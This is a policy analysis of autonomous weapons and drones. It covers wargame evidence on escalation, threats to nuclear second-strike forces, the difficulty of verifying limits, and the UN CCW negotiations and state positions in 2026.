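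The best evidence that machines can keep a crisis from escalating concerns what happens after a machine is lost. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the same American air operations staff. All the teams learned that forces from Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams were told it was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

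All three teams that had lost a crew planned air strikes, and most of them sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that had lost a drone used force. They preferred diplomatic protests and armed escorts for later flights, and some joked about the loss.

Lin-Greenberg considers seven teams too few for statistical analysis, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If three of the teams would have attacked whether they lost a crewed aircraft or a drone, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the crewed group. The players were responding to a script, though, and a real Katunia could have shot down a second drone the next day. Their response to losing one Predator is also weak evidence of how a state would respond to losing a hundred drones that were defending a fleet, because that loss would leave the fleet exposed.

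The game fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

However, a state that risks less by sending a drone may send drones more often. Lin-Greenberg accepts this and gives the example of Chinese drone flights near islands in the East China Sea that Japan also claims. Whether drones reduce the overall risk of war then depends on how many more incidents there are. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of leading to wider fighting and the loss of a drone only 2 per cent. Five drone losses carry about the same risk as one crewed loss. Ten carry an 18 per cent risk, so wider fighting becomes more likely if a military loses ten drones where it would once have lost one crewed aircraft.

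### Machines in wargames

The American research organisation RAND ran a wargame of a longer conflict, set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, recalls that the fighting escalated until people died, and that it was "a different game" afterwards. The team had wondered beforehand whether robots might just destroy each other without anyone caring.

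RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. This is risky because the other side may miss the signal, or may see only a force that has become quicker to shoot. RAND expects machines to be particularly poor at recognising signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. It also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because a state shows commitment by putting its own people in danger.

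RAND calls the study exploratory. It had no comparison game with crewed weapons, so it cannot show that the same crisis would have stayed calmer without the machines. Someone also has to decide how the weapons behave in any wargame about future weapons, and faster or more cautious machines might have changed what happened. The game is better evidence that such a sequence is possible than of how likely it is.

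Its findings are compatible with Lin-Greenberg's. In both, players treated a crisis differently once people had died. Machines may therefore calm a crisis while they destroy only each other, but this helps little if they fight around crewed ships and inhabited islands.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment from early 2023, which used two crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. Players were randomly assigned either to receive an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities or to be told that these were unknown. Everything else was the same, and Purple followed a script that became more aggressive in each of three rounds.

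In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 per cent of each group combined different kinds of response, and nobody relied on military action alone. Players who did not know Purple's capabilities put more effort into diplomacy, hoping to clear up the uncertainty.

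CSIS concludes that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory. That conclusion is too broad, because the experiment compared known with unknown AI capabilities and did not compare a crisis with AI to one without it. The players also did not have to deal with machines already shooting at each other. With about fifteen people in each group, a real difference of 30 versus 60 per cent would more often than not have failed to reach statistical significance. The experiment does support the narrower claim that experienced officials tend to look for ways to slow a crisis down when they have time to talk.

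Larger experiments could vary the weapons' speed and the amount of human control separately and count how often the same crisis escalates. A recent article in War on the Rocks calls for wargames like this, with AI players calibrated beforehand. Until researchers run such games many times, there is better evidence for the mechanisms each side of the argument proposes than for any estimate of the overall risk.

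### Swarms and nuclear weapons

Nuclear rivals deter each other mainly through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They protect it by moving missile launchers on lorries and hiding submarines at sea. A state that expects to lose these weapons in a first strike may feel it has to use them early.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how drones and sensors could threaten mobile launchers and submarines. Many drones could watch roads and forests for launchers, while software combined their images with other intelligence fast enough to track the launchers in near real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines heading for the open ocean.

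Finding a launcher is easier than destroying it, because it keeps moving while the attacker relays its position and sends a weapon. A drone flying at a Shahed's speed takes 33 minutes to cover 100 kilometres. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 22 kilometres, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 1,500 square kilometres. Armed drones already circling overhead would avoid this delay, but they would have to survive for hours above a country that was looking for them.

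The attacker would also have to destroy almost every launcher. If each of 50 launchers independently has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, two or three survive on average, and there is only an 8 per cent chance that none do. Even one surviving missile could destroy a city. Submarines are even harder to target. Horowitz notes that underwater drones have limited power and that messages travel poorly through water, so following a submarine continuously would take far more than better software.

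Some other parts of a nuclear force are much easier to hit. Altmann and Sauer point to antennas, sensors and air intakes, which a small explosive charge can damage. In Operation Spider's Web, quadcopters hit Russian bombers of nuclear-capable types that were parked in the open. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, part of the network that watches for nuclear missiles. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. But it still had other radars, and missiles in silos and on submarines, so these cases do not show how a state would react if it feared losing most of its deterrent.

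Attacks on warning and command systems may be more dangerous than attacks on the weapons themselves. Some states use the same radars and communications for nuclear and conventional forces, so an attacker may want to disable them just to win a conventional battle. The defender is then less able to tell whether a nuclear attack is coming. CSIS warns that blinding an opponent could trigger a "dead hand", an automated system for launching a retaliatory strike. Accounts of the Soviet version, Perimeter, differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

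Horowitz argues that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours may plan to launch nuclear missiles on warning, before enemy missiles land, or allow local commanders to launch without further orders. Either plan leaves less chance to catch a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he distrusted the new system and doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

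Horowitz also gives reasons to expect restraint. Militaries want to control their nuclear weapons, they test important systems strictly, and their war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz accepts that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter, and expects the danger to be greatest when people trust a new technology too much. For example, an attacker might rely on drones to find every launcher, or a defender might rely on software to identify every attack.

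Drones alone seem unlikely to enable a successful first strike against a large nuclear force. RAND found in a separate study for the US Air Force that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the risk is greatest when several work together. Drones that find launchers would matter most to a country that also has fast, accurate missiles to hit them. A rival that only suspected this combination would work might scatter its launchers or give local commanders permission to fire.

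Horowitz expects states that are less confident they could strike back after a nuclear attack to take more risks with automation. The United States has that confidence, so it can keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted to automate because they have more reason to fear losing their weapons in a first attack. A swarm might find most of their launchers even if it could find only some of a large country's.

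## What limits on autonomous weapons could achieve

Rival states could reduce the danger of surprise attacks and accidental battles by agreeing to limit their autonomous weapons. Each would then have to judge whether the other was keeping the agreement, and whether it could survive if the other cheated. Cold War inspectors could count and measure missiles, but autonomy is much harder to inspect, because a software update may overnight allow a drone that needed a pilot to choose its own targets.

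### Why inspectors would struggle

Suppose two rivals each own 10,000 drones and promise that none of them can choose a target. If 5 per cent of one side's drones carry forbidden software, inspectors who examine 50 at random have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the owner could keep the software on a server until it was needed, and inspectors who came before then would find nothing wrong. If 200 technicians took five minutes over each drone, they could install the software on all 10,000 in just over four hours.

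The hardware offers some clues. A drone that recognises targets needs a camera and a capable computer, such as those in the wrecks at Zaporizhzhia. But armies also want these parts so that drones can steer by the terrain when an enemy jams satellite navigation, and follow a target that a pilot has chosen. If a drone has no radio link or fibre-optic cable, nobody could have controlled it in flight, but nobody controls an ordinary Shahed in flight either.

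Inspectors could learn more from the software, but a rival who saw it would also learn which decoys fool it. Türkiye told the UN's expert group in September 2026 that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to avoid this disclosure. Each military would record the images and commands from every attack and give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the record. The military would hand over the record only if someone challenged the attack, and the fingerprint would expose any later editing. The record could show that a person approved a strike, but not that the weapon could not have struck without approval.

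Even in a stag hunt, where each state prefers restraint if its rival also shows it, an inspection would give a state confidence only about its rival's current software, which the rival could change within a week. Agreements are therefore more likely to last if a state that discovers cheating late still has time to respond.

### Four kinds of limit

The main proposals differ in what they would restrict and in how easily a rival could spot a violation:

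| Limit | What others could observe | What cheating would look like | Defence against mass attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Victims and wreckage | Software trained to attack people | Allowed, because drones and missiles are objects |
| Required human control | Published rules, records of disputed attacks | Approval without a real check, or no approval | Covered, but able to comply |
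| Limits on numbers or range | Factories, large launchers, test flights | Hidden stocks, larger fuel tanks | Depends on whether interceptors count |
| Rules for incidents | How machines behave near each other | Dangerous approaches blamed on faults | Unaffected |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that such weapons would nearly always risk breaking the laws of war, partly because they might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries soldiers may carry civilians later the same day, and a machine might not detect the change.

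These two rules would still allow automatic defence against Shaheds. They would forbid the reported test near Bakhmut if the drones picked out soldiers rather than the truck, and would forbid letting a drone choose a propane tank at a petrol station. Investigators could read the target list at Zaporizhzhia only because the computer was unencrypted, and a military that wanted to cheat would encrypt its computers. The rules would also do little for crisis stability, because missile launchers, warships and early-warning radars are military by nature, and a swarm that attacked only those could still make a rival fear for its nuclear weapons.

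A rule requiring human control would cover more weapons. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems set out one version in its draft *Rolling text* of December 2025, which it later revised. Under this draft, states should limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, and how many engagements it may carry out by itself. They should also ensure that someone can switch it off in time or that it disables itself. The draft leaves legal reviews and investigations to each state and provides for no outside inspection.

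A Patriot battery in automatic mode could meet most of these conditions, since its commander can limit the area, the time and the class of target. A limit on the number of engagements is harder to apply. If the commander allows fifty engagements and a hundred drones arrive, someone has to authorise the other fifty during the raid. If one command is enough, this takes only seconds, but the person giving it will have hardly checked anything.

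The definition the group settled on in September has no general exemption for defensive weapons. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose. He also distinguished between a class of targets from which the machine chooses and a specific group that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. A battery that fires at anything matching a stored description would therefore count as an autonomous weapon, but an officer who selects a raid of sixty drones as the target and approves all sixty engagements with one button may not be using one.

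A rival could not easily tell whether a state was following a rule that commanders must judge targets themselves. From the outside, an attack looks the same whether the commander studied the target for a minute or accepted the machine's suggestion without checking it.

Limits on numbers and range have worked for larger weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases and watched factory gates. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

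A cap on long-range jet drones might work in a similar way, since a state needs specialised factories to build thousands of them. A cap on quadcopters would be nearly impossible to enforce because they are easy to hide, as Operation Spider's Web showed. That raid also shows how a state could evade a range limit, since lorries carried the short-range drones to bases deep inside Russia. In the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, a limit of 100 kilometres would let each side attack ships near its own coast but not the other's territory. China could get round the limit by launching drones from ships.

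A range limit would spare most interceptor drones because they fly only short distances. A limit on numbers is harder to design. If it counts interceptors, a state has to give up some of its defence to keep attack drones. If it excludes them, a state can, by making interceptors, build up the factories, motors and guidance software it would need to produce attack drones quickly.

### Rules for encounters between machines

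Limits on how machines behave when they meet are the easiest to check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which barred their ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss violations. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

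Such an agreement could set a minimum distance between rival swarms and a signal for asking the other side to recall its machines. Two drones 10 kilometres apart and closing at 360 km/h would reach each other in 100 seconds, which is enough time for an officer to order a retreat but not for a government to meet.

Each side could check the distance with its own radar, without access to the other's software. A state could still send its drones too close and blame a fault, but repeated faults would be hard to believe. The agreement would leave defences as they are, so states would give up little by signing it. It would help prevent an accidental exchange of fire like the one Altmann and Sauer imagine, but would not stop a state that had decided to attack.

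### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Most of the negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. The expert group met for 30 days over three years before it adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report contains a definition and a set of elements that a future agreement might include, but it is not binding.

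The text became weaker on the way to consensus. The July draft no longer contained the restriction to objects that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people. A week after the report's adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria's statement appears in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated United Nations transcript.

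In November, the convention's members met in Geneva to decide on the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But any member could block the proposal, and the United States and Russia opposed it.

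On 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an agreement. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Both descriptions are fair. The group must now draft an agreement rather than a list of elements, but the states most able to build large autonomous forces have not committed to any limit.

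The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but these do not bind anyone:

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command, committee vote, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

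The third row comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Another resolution won 163 votes in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has therefore stayed about the same since 2024, and more resolutions are unlikely to change the position of the states that vote against them.

### What the main states want

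At the September meeting, the United States praised the new definition and asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies. It also proposed, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons. In November it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. In 2025 it had called the expert group the best forum for this work. It has also become warier of UN resolutions on military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that it voted against one in 2025 after supporting a similar one the year before.

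Russia told the September meeting that existing law already covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that people should control the weapons but wants each state to decide how, which would leave other states with nothing to check. Russia also voted against the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the goal of the 2024 resolution unacceptable in its *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

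China sounds closer to the treaty's supporters, but it could support a ban on the weapons it considers unacceptable without giving up much. In September it said it supports the continued development of rules within the convention. In a 2022 working paper, however, it described unacceptable weapons as those with all five of these features: they are lethal, have no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, and the drones at Zaporizhzhia would fall outside this description because people had chosen the site.

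Supporters of a treaty argue that drafting can start now. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the group's text was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria told the 2026 meeting that another round of discussion would not settle the questions the group had left open.

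These states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could face similar pressure, especially since software is harder to define and find than landmines. Even South Africa, which wants binding rules, warned in September against moving the talks to another forum.

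### Voluntary promises

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states promise to test their systems, define what each is for and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and does not provide for inspections. It mainly gives friendly militaries a common standard, which could prevent some accidents but cannot reassure a rival that has not endorsed it.

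The United States and China did make one joint promise on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check that the other is keeping this promise, but both have a strong reason to keep it, since a government that let software launch its missiles would endanger itself. The statement covers neither conventional drones that might hunt for missile launchers nor software that warns of an attack. A president could therefore make the final decision personally but base it on a false alarm from that software.

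A year later, a General Assembly committee voted on a broader resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command and communications. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the eight states that voted against. Their votes suggest that agreement becomes harder once a text covers more than the final decision to launch, though they do not show that these states want machines to make that decision.

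### Ukraine's restraint in war

Ukraine limits its own weapons without a treaty, even while fighting a larger enemy. Taken literally, its reported ban on AI in the final stage of an attack would forbid much of what its drones already do, including the automatic final guidance of many interceptors. The ban makes more sense as a limit on letting machines choose people as targets, which would fit the human check that Auterion's chief executive describes.

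How many attacks the rule prevents depends on whether the pilot can identify the target before losing contact with the drone. Suppose jamming cuts the link one kilometre from the target. A pilot who can recognise a tank from two kilometres away can lock the drone on to it beforehand, so the attack can go ahead. If trees hide a group of soldiers until the drone is 300 metres away, the drone has to select the target without the pilot, which the rule forbids, or abandon the attack. If that happens to 60 of 100 drones, the rule prevents up to 60 attacks. More jamming or a shortage of pilots would increase the pressure to relax the rule.

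The drone maker Kokhanovskyy wants the rule changed. Ukraine could let interceptors attack Shaheds autonomously without letting machines attack people, because Shaheds have no crew. The military would still have to limit where and when the interceptors fly to protect friendly aircraft.

The Bakhmut test also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a national rule. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukrainian forces departed from their own policy in mid-2024, and the public learned of it two years later only because a developer spoke about it. There was no video from the drones, so Ukraine had no recording of the attack to show an inspector.

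Russia cannot rely on such a rule, but Ukraine may have its own reasons to keep it. Soldiers from both sides are often close together at the front, so a drone that attacks any soldier it recognises could kill Ukrainians.
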